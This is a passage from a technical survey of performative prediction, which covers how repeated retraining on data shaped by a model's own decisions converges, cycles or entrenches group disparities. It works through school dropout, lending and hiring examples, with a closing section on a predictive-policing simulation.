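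A simple example shows how far apart the two can be. A school's students all look alike in its records, so it predicts the same probability of dropping out, *p*, for everyone. The true probability is 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The school measures its error by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for dropping out, 0 for graduating). For a given set of records, the observed dropout rate is the prediction that minimises this error.

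If the school starts by predicting 0, then 20% of students drop out, so it retrains and predicts 0.2. Then 30% drop out, and with further retraining the rate rises to 35% and continues towards 40%. At a prediction of 0.4, exactly 40% drop out and retraining changes nothing. The average squared error there is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the school had kept predicting 0, only 20% would have dropped out, and the error would have been 0.20.

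The performative risk in this example is 0.2 + 0.1*p, so every reduction in the prediction lowers it. The stable point is therefore not even a local optimum. If the school lowered its prediction from 0.4 to 0.39, dropout would fall to 39.5% and the error would fall from 0.24 to 0.239. But based on its records, the school would expect the error to rise slightly to 0.2401, because that is the error of a 0.39 prediction on a fixed set of students with 40% dropout.

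The stable prediction is also perfectly calibrated, because the school predicts a 40% risk and 40% of students drop out. Predicting a 0% risk leads to fewer dropouts, but it is inaccurate because 20% of students still drop out, and a school that started with this prediction would abandon it at the first retraining. Starting from a better model therefore doesn't help this school if it keeps retraining in the usual way.

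### When retraining has only one destination

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

εβ/γ < 1.

The three quantities describe how strongly a change in the model comes back to affect the next model:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data change when the model changes. The paper measures the change by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move the cases in one distribution to turn it into the other.
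- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a case or a parameter changes. It therefore limits how much a shift in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the model.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A high value means that the data hold the fitted model firmly in place.

If two models are a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ*d*. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two retrained models are at most εβ*d*/γ apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two different models closer together. Retraining doesn't move stable points, so there can't be more than one.

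For the school, ε is 0.5, since raising the prediction by one point raises dropout by half a point. The squared error has β = 2 and γ = 2, so εβ/γ is 0.5. The distance to the stable point therefore halves with each retraining, and a school that starts at 0 comes within 0.4 percentage points of it after seven retrainings.

The starting model has no lasting effect under this condition. A prejudiced first model or an unlucky first year fades away, unlike the ten early loans that permanently excluded group B. The only thing left to ask about the long run is whether the single stable point is a good one. (With limited data in each round, retraining ends up near the stable point instead of exactly on it. The original proof for that case requires the ratio to be below one half, and a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of characteristics recorded.)

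The theorem needs all of its assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a smooth loss that is convex but not strongly convex, in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the performative effect. Requiring strong convexity limits where the theorem applies in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that two of the most common losses, squared error for linear models and log loss, are not strongly convex on each individual case unless the organisation adds a penalty on large parameters.

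The condition is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. In a credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining with one small step per round converged at low sensitivities, although none of these sensitivities met the theoretical condition for that method. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions to several decision-makers who retrain at once and to populations that react over time. Convergence in these settings also depends on limits to how strongly the data respond.

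### How bad the only stable point can be

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable point lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every performative optimum, where *L* limits how much the loss can change when the data change. For the school, *L* is 1 and the bound is 0.5. The optimum must therefore lie between 0 and 0.9, which rules out very little. The actual distance between the stable point and the optimum is 0.4. The bound is useful only when performative effects are weak relative to γ.

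The table below shows results for different values of the feedback strength *e*, which is 0.5 at the original school. The dropout probability is now 0.2 + *ep*, and the performative risk is 0.2 + (*e* − 0.4)*p* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*². Retraining converges in every row.

| Feedback strength *e* | Stable prediction (and dropout rate) | Squared error there | Most accurate prediction | Dropout rate under it | Squared error there |
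|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.160 | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 0.25 | 26.7% | 0.196 | 15% | 23.8% | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.240 | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.250 | 0% or 100% | 20% or 80% | 0.200 |
| 0.7 | 66.7% | 0.222 | 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

At a strength of 0.25, the school loses little accuracy by retraining. At 0.6, retraining reliably leads it to a stable point that has the highest performative risk of any prediction it could make. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this can happen whenever εβ/γ is between one half and 1. In their example, a model has the loss −βθ*z* + (γ/2)θ², and deploying it produces the single data value *z* = εθ. The performative risk is then (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Retraining converges to θ = 0, but once ε exceeds γ/(2β), the risk is highest at 0 and falls as θ moves away from it in either direction. If the organisation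 can choose from a wide enough range of parameters, the gap between the stable point and the optimum can be arbitrarily large.

Miller and colleagues also show that when the strength is below one half, and the data's response meets one further condition, the performative risk has a single minimum. An organisation that could measure this risk could then find the optimum by repeatedly adjusting its model to reduce it. Ordinary retraining does not do this, and the school with a strength of 0.25 still settles above its optimum.

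The last row of the table shows that accuracy can be a bad goal. The most accurate policy there is to predict that everyone will drop out, which makes 90% of them do so. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions that the loss can instead reward an outcome directly. For instance, the school could count a loss of 1 for each dropout, whatever it had predicted. The performative optimum would then be to predict 0 in every row where predictions matter. But changing the loss would not fix ordinary retraining. Past students have already dropped out or graduated, so all models have the same loss on a fixed set of records, and every model is a stable point.

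The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence events and still come true, but they did not show how to find such forecasts. Perdomo's paper gives efficient algorithms for finding them when predictions affect outcomes but not people's features, even if the outcomes change abruptly in response. The algorithms may choose among several predictions at random.

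The resulting forecasts can pass a demanding test called multicalibration, which requires them to be right on average within each of many groups as well as overall. Perdomo proves that suitably multicalibrated forecasts are stable for squared error, but that some of them have the highest possible performative risk and explain none of the variation in outcomes. The school with a strength of 0.6 is a simple example, since it predicts a 50% risk for every student and half of them drop out. An auditor with only the school's records would see an accurate forecast of an unpredictable event, although a different prediction would have made the event more predictable.

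### Two stable points and a starting model that decides between them

When the theorem's condition fails, the starting model can affect which prediction the school settles on. Suppose a second school gives less support to students whose predicted risk is 50% or higher, so dropout is 20% when the predicted risk is under 50% and 70% otherwise. If the school starts with a prediction under 50%, it observes 20% dropout and keeps predicting 20%. If it starts at 50% or above, it observes 70% dropout and keeps predicting 70%.

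Both predictions are stable and perfectly calibrated. The lower one is the performative optimum, with a squared error of 0.16 against 0.21, and it keeps half the students from dropping out. The upper one is a local optimum, so small changes to the prediction would make it less accurate. The theorem does not apply because this school has no finite sensitivity. Raising the prediction from just under 50% to 50%, an arbitrarily small change, raises dropout by 50 percentage points.

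The second school could leave its trap by using a prediction below 50% for one year, after which ordinary retraining would keep it at the better point. The first school needs a different remedy because, after a year at a lower prediction, retraining would return it to 40%.

Chance can also move the second school between the two points if it retrains only on its latest cohort and the cohort is small. With ten students and a true dropout rate of 70%, there is about a 5% chance that four or fewer drop out and the next prediction falls below 50%. At a true rate of 20%, there is about a 3% chance that five or more drop out and the school moves the other way. A very small school would therefore move back and forth over the years. With 100 students, the estimate is more precise, so the chance of escaping the upper point in a given year falls to about one in 100,000.

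Several stable points can also occur without a sudden jump. For a school that makes one prediction, retraining replaces *p* with the dropout rate that *p* produces. The stable points are where the graph of that rate against *p* crosses the diagonal. If the graph's slope is always below 1, it can cross only once, which is the theorem in one dimension. A smooth S-shaped curve with a steep middle can cross three times. Retraining then moves *p* away from the middle crossing and towards the lower or upper one, depending on where *p* starts. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) gives conditions under which, in problems with several separate equilibria, gradual retraining from a given region ends at or near a particular local optimum. According to the paper, the starting model is likely to have a significant effect in many real settings.

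### Predictions that defeat themselves

Schools usually predict dropout to prevent it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to students with low predictions. We can model successful help by swapping the second school's two rates. Now 70% of students drop out if their predicted risk is under 50%, because they get no help, and 20% drop out otherwise.

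This school has no stable point. If it predicts 70% dropout, it helps everyone and 20% drop out. After retraining, it predicts 20%, so it withdraws the help and 70% drop out. The cycle repeats, and every second cohort goes without help. Perdomo and colleagues use a more extreme version of this example, with outcomes of 0 and 1, to show that stable points may not exist. The average squared error over the cycle is 0.435. A constant prediction of 50% would have an error of 0.25 and keep dropout at 20%, but the school would abandon it at the next retraining because it would be higher than the observed dropout rate.

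The stable point is missing because of the jump. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one stable point exists if the model's parameters have a bounded range, the loss is convex and continuous, and the data respond to the model with any finite sensitivity. Retraining may still fail to reach one.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by allowing mixtures, in which the organisation picks one of several models at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Suppose the swapped school retrains on all its past cohorts instead of only the latest. Its prediction then hovers around 50%. Whenever it falls just below 50%, the next cohort gets no help and the high dropout rate pushes the prediction up again. In the long run, about 60% of cohorts get no help and 40% get help, which keeps the overall dropout rate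 at 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. A mixture of the school's past predictions is approximately stable.

Their main theorem applies to any no-regret online algorithm. In each round, such an algorithm chooses a model and then sees new data, which may depend on its choice. Over a long run, its average loss is almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Unlike in a bandit problem, regret here compares the two losses on the data that the algorithm's own models produced, rather than scoring the alternative model on the data it would have produced.

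Stability involves the same comparison, so the proof is short. If an organisation runs the algorithm for *T* rounds and then chooses at random among the *T* models, no other single model can outperform that choice on the resulting data by more than the total regret divided by *T*, on average. This bound shrinks roughly as log *T*/*T* for strongly convex losses and as 1/√*T* for losses that are only convex. The proof requires a bounded loss but no limit on how people respond to predictions. Farina and Perdomo extend it to several organisations that influence the same population, and to people who respond to the whole history of past models. Their companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), finds stable mixtures with few deployments, which matters if each deployment takes a school year.

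Farina and Perdomo think their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops, but these methods can still get trapped. If the second school starts at 70% and retrains on all its records, every cohort matches the prediction and regret stays low, yet the school never finds the better point. The swapped school has a different problem, because its mixture has the same squared error as a constant prediction of 50%, 0.25, but the constant prediction would reduce dropout from 50% to 20%. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk, and they leave open under which conditions stable solutions would also be optimal.

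### Stable models that exist but are hard to find

Mixtures may be awkward to use, since a school might not want to choose at random which of several models it applies to a student. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard it is to find a single stable model when one must exist but the ratio εβ/γ exceeds 1.

Finding a stable model is provably PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem thought unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. The proof uses a squared loss and a model whose parameters *x* produce the single data value *g*(*x*). The best fit to that value is *g*(*x*), so the model is stable exactly when *x* = *g*(*x*). An algorithm that always found stable models would therefore also solve this equation for a wide range of functions *g*, including ones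 that encode hard games.

Hard cases exist very close to the threshold. If the organisation accepts an error of 0.001 in the stability condition, they exist at a ratio of about 1.07. If it accepts a larger error, they appear only at higher ratios. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without any assumption about which problems are hard, that a method that learns only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds.

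These are worst-case results for models with many parameters that affect each other. A school that makes a single prediction, with a continuous response curve, can find a stable point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The results therefore rule out a general method that is always efficient, unless every PPAD problem can be solved efficiently, but they don't show that a typical credit model is hard to stabilise.

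A stronger penalty on large parameters would raise γ and could bring the ratio below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the stronger penalty could also remove the stable points the organisation cared about.

### Retraining with a penalty and the stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, defends such penalties for a particular kind of feedback. He assumes that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video on a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch. If the platform deploys model *h*, the average outcome for an item with features *x* is

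α*f*\*(*x*) + β*h*(*x*).

Here *f*\* is the stable signal, α is its strength and β is now the strength of the feedback (not the smoothness of the loss). Each retraining minimises squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. For an item with average outcome *m*, the best prediction is *m*/(1 + δ). The new model is therefore

(α*f*\* + β × old model)/(1 + δ).

Each round of retraining multiplies the influence of the starting model by β/(1 + δ). If the penalty is large enough to make this factor smaller than 1 in absolute value, that influence shrinks toward zero and the model converges to α*f*\*/(1 + δ − β). With positive feedback, this limit is a positive multiple of the stable signal, however strong the feedback is.

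Suppose visitors would watch video A for one minute and video B for two without the platform's influence, and each predicted minute adds three minutes of watching because the platform displays the video more prominently. The platform starts with predictions of 10 minutes for A and 2 for B. Without a penalty, the predictions grow to 31 and 8, then 94 and 26, and A stays ahead permanently. With a penalty of δ = 5, the predictions shrink, and B overtakes A at the fifth retraining. They settle at 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B, in the right order and proportion.

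The actual watch times at that point are two and four minutes, six times the predictions. Retraining has recovered the direction of the signal (the items' relative values) but not the size of the outcomes. In this simple model, two rounds of retraining are enough to estimate the feedback strength and correct the scale. The stable point of the original problem, which has no penalty, would be useless here because its predicted watch times, −0.5 and −1 minutes, are impossible and rank the worse video first.

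Rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round has a similar effect. If 90% of the response comes from the platform's display and 10% from quality, one measure of the angle between the model and the signal shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so it falls a hundredfold within 44 rounds. This holds for every starting model except one that points in exactly the opposite direction to the signal.

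Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on their own output. If each new training set contains 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model, the difference between the model's distribution and the human one halves about every seven rounds. If developers instead keep all old data and add new material in the same proportions, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the archive, so halving the remaining difference eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

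This is consistent with the hardness result, even though that result also covers responses that are linear plus a constant. In the hard cases, the parameters have upper and lower limits, and it is difficult to work out which limits the stable model will reach. Hardt's predictions can take any value, so his stable point solves an ordinary linear equation.

Hardt's guarantee about direction also requires equally strong feedback for all items. If each predicted minute adds four minutes to A's watch time but one to B's, retraining with δ = 5 settles at 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. A, the worse video, then ranks first from every starting point because it benefits more from being shown. Hardt proves convergence even with unequal feedback, but notes that the stable point of the original problem may not point in the direction of the signal. Unequal feedback could rank one group of people permanently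 below another in the same way. The signal may also be undesirable, because a prejudice that existed before the model is as independent of the model as quality is.

The theorem does not cover selective labels. Hardt lets the model change how often each kind of case appears in the data, but every kind must keep appearing. With unlimited data, the best prediction for a kind of case stays the same however rarely that kind appears. A lender that refuses everyone in group B does not meet the requirement that every kind keep appearing, because its data then include no cases from group B.

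The theorem also doesn't cover the second school, whose dropout rate jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold instead of rising steadily with the prediction. A penalty there can help or harm, depending on whether the school predicts dropout or graduation. With δ = 1, each new prediction is half the observed rate. If the school predicts dropout, even a 70% rate leads to a prediction of 35%, which is below the threshold, and dropout falls to 20%. If it predicts graduation, an 80% graduation rate leads to a prediction of 40%, so the school withdraws support and 70% of students drop out. In both cases the final outcome doesn't depend on the starting model, but when the school predicts graduation, retraining always ends at the 70% dropout rate.

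## Economic models of lasting differences between groups

The second school in the previous section had two stable points, and its first prediction determined which one it reached. If two groups respond to predictions as that school's students did, they can settle at different points even if they are otherwise identical. Economists used this idea to explain discrimination long before computer scientists studied retraining.

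### How identical groups reach different equilibria

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents the standard model. Many employers decide whether to promote workers to a demanding job. Every worker wants the promotion, but only trained workers do the job well. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Training costs vary between workers but have the same distribution in the two groups of workers. An employer sees a worker's group and test score, but not whether the worker has trained.

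Let π be the share of a group that employers believe to be trained, and let *r* be the gain from promoting a trained worker divided by the loss from promoting an untrained one. Let φ(*s*) measure how much likelier a score of *s* is for an untrained worker than for a trained one, which falls as *s* rises. An employer profits on average from promoting a worker with score *s* if

*r* ≥ φ(*s*)(1 − π)/π.

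The lowest score that meets this condition is the employer's standard, *s*\*(π). A lower opinion of the group leads to a higher standard.

Workers respond to the standard. If promotion is worth ω, then training is worth

β(*s*) = ω[*F*ᵤ(*s*) − *F*_q(*s*)],

where *F*ᵤ and *F*_q are the shares of untrained and trained workers who score below *s*. A worker trains if the cost is no higher than this, so the share who train is *G*(β(*s*)), where *G*(*c*) is the share of workers with costs of at most *c*. Employers' beliefs are correct when

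π = *G*(β(*s*\*(π))).

Training is worth little to workers if the standard is very low, because nearly everyone gets promoted, or very high, because almost nobody does. The equation can therefore have several solutions. Coate and Loury prove that it has at least two solutions above zero if, at some standard, the share of workers who would train is larger than the share employers must believe are trained for that standard to be their best choice. Each group can then be at a different solution.

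In a simplified version of their model, the test result can be pass, fail or unclear. Suppose trained workers pass 70% of the time, untrained workers fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 2 by promoting a trained worker and loses 3 by promoting an untrained one. It therefore promotes workers with unclear results only if it believes that at least half of their group has trained. Promotion is worth 0.7 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

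| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe to be trained | 56% | 49% |
| Promotion after an unclear result | Yes | No |
| Chance of promotion if trained | 100% | 70% |
| Chance of promotion if untrained | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Share who train | 56% | 49% |
| Share who get promoted | 65% | 34% |

Both beliefs are accurate, and they persist despite small errors because any belief below 50% leads to the same treatment. A difference of seven points in training produces a difference of 31 points in promotions. Employers also lose, because they earn 0.69 per worker from group B and 0.86 from group A.

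### False beliefs and beliefs that have become true

More loans would have corrected the false belief of the lender that stopped lending to group B. The same remedy fails here because the employers' belief about group B is true. Suppose one employer experiments by promoting B workers with unclear results. Out of every 1,000 B workers it meets, it promotes an extra 147 who are trained, gaining 294, and an extra 102 who are not, losing 306. It concludes from the net loss of 12 that its old standard was right.

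The experiment fails because workers decided whether to train based on what employers in general do. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together, or a government would have to intervene. They make an exception for an employer whose workers decide after joining whether to train. Such an employer could change its standard and wait for them to respond. With the numbers above, it would at first lose 0.012 per B worker, but once 56% trained it would earn 0.17 more per worker than before.

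An employer can be right that 49% of group B has trained but wrong about why. If it attributes the figure to a lack of ability, it will expect the figure to stay at 49% under any standard, and its records contain no evidence against this. Trying out a few more members of a group can correct a false belief about how they perform now, but to learn how they would perform under a different policy, the employer has to make that policy known and keep it in place long enough for people to react.

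### Equal promotion rates and subsidies

A government might require employers to promote both groups at the same rate. If group B makes up 5% of workers, the cheapest way for employers to comply is to leave group A's standard alone and promote more B workers, including some who failed the test. But workers who may be promoted after failing have less reason to train. In the example, training in group B falls from 49% to 44%, and employers promote 21% of the B workers who fail. Both groups now have a promotion rate of 65%, but employers correctly believe that fewer B workers train than before. If the government lifts the rule, employers return to their old standard and training in group B returns to 49%.

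Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. They also prove that equal promotion rates eliminate the stereotype if raising the standard always reduces promotions, even after workers adjust their training. As a rough guide, this condition holds if the test is a weak measure of training, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the most favourable standard.

Laboratory evidence supports the harmful prediction less than the benign one. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) reproduced most features of the outcome in which the stereotype disappears, but their participants' behaviour departed from the patronising equilibrium. An earlier version of the study, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), attributes the departure to a certainty effect (the extra weight people give to sure outcomes), which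 led participants to invest more than the theory predicts.

Coate and Loury favour paying workers for getting promoted over paying employers for promoting them. A bonus of 0.02 for each promoted B worker would raise training in group B from 49% to 50.4%. Employers would then start promoting workers with unclear results, and 56% would train even after the bonus ended. A small payment to employers would work here too, but one above 3 would make it profitable to promote everybody, so nobody would train. In some cases of the general model, no payment to employers removes the stereotype. A large enough bonus to workers does remove it, unless employers promote nobody from the group, because workers then have no chance of earning the bonus. Coate and Loury think only a promotion requirement could help in that case.

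### Retrained classifiers when people invest

In Coate and Loury's model, test scores mean the same thing in both groups. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and lets an institution choose any classifier based on any features. In each round, people train if it is worthwhile under the current classifier, and the institution then refits the classifier to maximise profit.

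If one rule perfectly separates trained from untrained people in every group, there is only one equilibrium in which anyone trains, and it is the best possible one for every group. For a single group, a nearly perfect rule gives nearly the same result unless the initial share of trained people is extreme.

Problems arise when each group has its own perfect rule but the institution has to use one rule for both. Suppose trained members of group A score evenly between 50 and 100 on a test, and untrained members between 0 and 50. In group B the dividing line is 70 instead of 50. The groups are the same size. The employer gains 1 from each trained hire and loses 1 from each untrained hire, a job is worth 0.5 to the worker, and training costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

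| Cutoff | Share of A who train | Share of B who train | Employer's profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for both | 50% | 36% | 0.34 |
| 58 for both | 42% | 42% | 0.33 |
| 70 for both | 30% | 50% | 0.34 |
| 50 for A, 70 for B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

At a cutoff of 50, the employer hires 29% of untrained B applicants, so B applicants have less reason to train. It won't raise the cutoff, because each extra point would exclude more trained A applicants than untrained B applicants. At 70, it rejects 40% of trained A applicants, so fewer A applicants train, and the employer has too little to gain from lowering the cutoff. Both cutoffs are stable, so the initial training rates determine which group ends up worse off. At 58, the employer treats the groups equally, but a small disturbance moves the cutoff to 50 or 70.

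Separate cutoffs solve the problem here for both the employer and the applicants. They can backfire when no rule separates trained from untrained people perfectly, even within a group. A single group can then have both a good and a bad equilibrium, as in Coate and Loury's model. A shared rule may pull up a group with a low initial rate of training, whereas a separate rule can leave it in its bad equilibrium. In a simulation based on American credit scores, separate rules changed the final rates by less than three percentage points, raising them for white and Asian people and lowering them for Black and Hispanic people. With other assumed costs of investing, the effects were large and depended on the initial rates.

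Subsidising the cost of training is more dependable. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium without a subsidy, there is a higher one with a subsidy, even if no classifier is perfect. But the higher equilibrium may not be stable. As they lowered the average cost for Black people in the simulation, the group's final rate rose at first, but very large subsidies made the system cycle and lowered the group's average rate. Large subsidies also reduced investment in other groups.

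The institution in this model knows its error rates even for the people it rejects, whereas a real employer would usually face selective labels as well.

### Users who leave

A group can also fall behind because its members stop using a system that serves them badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this process. In each round, each group gains a fixed number of new users and keeps a share of its existing users, and that share falls as their average loss rises. The developer retrains the system on its current users.

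In one example, the system predicts a single number for everyone. The right number is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and a user with squared error *x* stays each round with probability e^(−*x*). Suppose each group gains 1,000 users per round. If the groups are equal in size, the system predicts 0, users in both groups have a squared error of 1, and each group stays at about 1,582 users.

Suppose chance gives group A 55% of the users. The best prediction becomes 0.1, which lowers A's loss to 0.81 and raises B's to 1.21. Then 44% of A's users stay but only 30% of B's, and A's share rises to 55.5%. Small leads grow by about a tenth each round. The prediction eventually approaches 1, B's loss approaches 4, and about 98% of B's users leave after one round. If the developer minimises absolute error instead, the system switches to the larger group's number as soon as the groups differ in size,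 and no pattern of user departures can keep it at 0.

The developer would see average loss fall towards zero, because almost everyone left belongs to group A. By that measure the system has improved.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training against the worst case. The developer minimises the highest average loss that any moderate reweighting of the data could produce, rather than the average loss on the data as it stands. This gives extra weight to cases with large losses. The developer needs to know how small a group to protect, but not who belongs to which group. In a simulation with two groups that both started with accurate predictions, ordinary retraining usually failed one of them after about 300 rounds, while the worst-case method kept accuracy at around 80%.

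Hashimoto and colleagues also asked crowd workers to copy out tweets using autocomplete systems, and collected 1,000 responses. For tweets in African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for tweets in standard American English. The changes in user numbers were simulated, and the workers typed assigned tweets instead of their own words, so the study doesn't show that speakers of a dialect actually leave. The researchers advise against using the method for decisions about loans or admissions, since the cases it protects may not match any real disadvantaged group.

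### Making stable points fairer

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) connects such results to the theory of stable points. The paper constructs one system in which retraining converges while a group disappears from the data, and another in which the groups keep their shares of the data but the gap in their losses grows because people adjust their features to win approval. Proving that retraining converges therefore doesn't establish how the stable point treats each group. The constructions prove that these outcomes can occur, but don't show that they are common.

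Jin and colleagues show that an obvious remedy, penalizing differences between the groups' losses at each retraining, can remove the convexity that convergence proofs rely on. In their example, one group's loss is (1 + θ)² and the other's is (1 − 2θ)². The losses are equal at θ = 0, where both are 1, and at θ = 2, where both are 9. A penalty on the gap is zero at both points, although the second model is much worse for both groups.

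They also argue that repeated worst-case training may never settle, using an example in which the prediction alternates between 0.2 and −0.2. This example is less convincing because it fixes the least favourable weights for the groups before fitting a model. Hashimoto and colleagues' method instead chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss across all permitted weights. In this example, it would predict 0 immediately and stay there, because 0 gives both groups the same loss.

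The proposed fix penalises large losses instead of differences. In each round the developer minimises

*L*(θ) + ρ Σ *p*ₛ*L*ₛ(θ)²,

where *L* is the average loss, *L*ₛ is the loss of group *s*, *p*ₛ is the group's share of the data, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring makes high losses count for more and keeps the objective convex. A variant squares each person's loss and so needs no information about groups. A third version gives each group a weight based on its loss in the previous round.

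A penalty of ρ = 0.5 makes the equal split stable in the system with users at 1 and −1. The prediction still shifts towards the larger group, but only half as far as it does without the penalty, and a small lead shrinks by about a quarter each round.

Jin and colleagues prove that retraining with their penalties converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, and that a stronger penalty requires a weaker response. They also prove that, for two groups whose shares depend on their losses, a stronger penalty never widens the loss gap at the stable point, assuming the larger group always has the lower loss. In their experiments on credit data with simulated reactions, the penalty on individual losses appeared to narrow the gap most.

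### Whether a fairness constraint helps in the long run

Organisations more often apply a fixed fairness rule at each retraining. Two common rules are equal selection rates, where a lender accepts the same share of each group, and equal true positive rates, where it accepts the same share of those in each group who would repay. Researchers disagree about the long-run effects of these rules largely because they assume different things about what happens to people after a decision.

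Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, follow credit scores through a single round of lending. Suppose repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%, but the lender needs an 80% chance to break even. In group B, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 75% chance and 50% have a 40% chance. The lender approves applicants in order of their chance of repaying, highest first.

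| Share of group B that gets loans | Average change in score across group B |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable for the lender) | +7 points |
| 50% | +10.75 points |
| 70% | +2.75 points |
| 80% | −1.25 points |

A rule of equal selection rates can help group B if the lender accepts half of group A, but it can leave B worse off than no loans at all if the lender accepts 80% of A. The danger is greatest when B is small, because the lender then complies by matching B's rate to A's and barely changes its lending to A. The patronising equilibrium also required a small minority.

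Requiring equal true positive rates is often more cautious, but can also make the lender accept fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule. Liu, Dean and colleagues find that neither rule is better in all settings. They suggest raising the group's expected scores directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) likewise constrains the later effects of a model's predictions. Both approaches need a good estimate of those effects.

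The case for a constraint is stronger if the lender underestimates the group, as Liu, Dean and colleagues also show. The original trapped lender is an extreme case. It expects to lose twice as much on a loan to B as it gains on a loan to A. Under a rule requiring equal selection rates, it would therefore lend to both groups if A had more than twice as many applicants as B. It would correct its estimate for B from the new loans and keep lending to B even if the rule were removed. If A had fewer applicants than that, the lender would comply by refusing everyone.

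Over many rounds, the result also depends on how people respond to acceptance and rejection. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) distinguish a "leg-up" effect, where acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified in the next round, from a "lack of motivation" effect, where acceptance makes them less likely to be qualified.

Suppose the people a lender accepts from group A have an 80% chance of being qualified in the next round, and those it rejects have a 40% chance. For group B, the chances are 70% and 30%. If the lender accepts 70% of A and 30% of B, then 68% of A and 42% of B are qualified in the next round, a gap of 26 points. Accepting half of each group narrows the gap to 10 points. If the chances for accepted and rejected people are swapped within each group, accepting 55% of A and 45% of B produces a gap of 6 points, and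 accepting half of each group widens it to 10.

Zhang and colleagues prove this reversal for both fairness rules when scores mean the same thing in both groups but the groups respond differently. They also consider groups that respond the same way, but where unqualified members of B tend to score lower than unqualified members of A. Under some further conditions, if there is a leg-up effect, requiring equal true positive rates narrows the gap, while requiring equal selection rates either narrows it or puts group A behind. If the groups would have become equal without any rule, imposing one creates a gap when their scores are distributed differently.

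The outcome therefore depends on how acceptance changes people and whether the same score means the same thing in each group. Zhang and colleagues used real credit and criminal-justice records in their simulations, but each dataset covers only one point in time, so they had to assume how people respond to decisions.

They also restrict their comparisons to cases with a single equilibrium. If qualification rates converge to that equilibrium, the groups return to their old rates after a temporary constraint ends. In Coate and Loury's model, a temporary measure can make a lasting difference because each group has a second equilibrium to move to.

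## Simulations of repeated retraining

Researchers use simulations to study retraining in systems too complex to analyse on paper, unlike the simple schools and lenders in the proofs. Examples include a crime forecast for a whole city and a risk score built from dozens of hospital measurements. Researchers usually start from real records, choose a rule for how each decision changes the next batch of records, and retrain the model many times. The results depend on the rule they chose.

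### Predicted drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac simulated the use of PredPol against drug crime in Oakland, California. The city's police turned down predictive policing, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported, so there is no real deployment to compare with the simulation.

To judge the predictions, the study estimated drug use without relying on police data. It combined a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents who match the city's demographics, with a 2011 national health survey that asks about drug use. By this estimate, rates of drug use were fairly even across the city. But the police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

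PredPol's published algorithm adapts a method for forecasting earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares and predicts the next day's crime rate in each:

rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω*a*)

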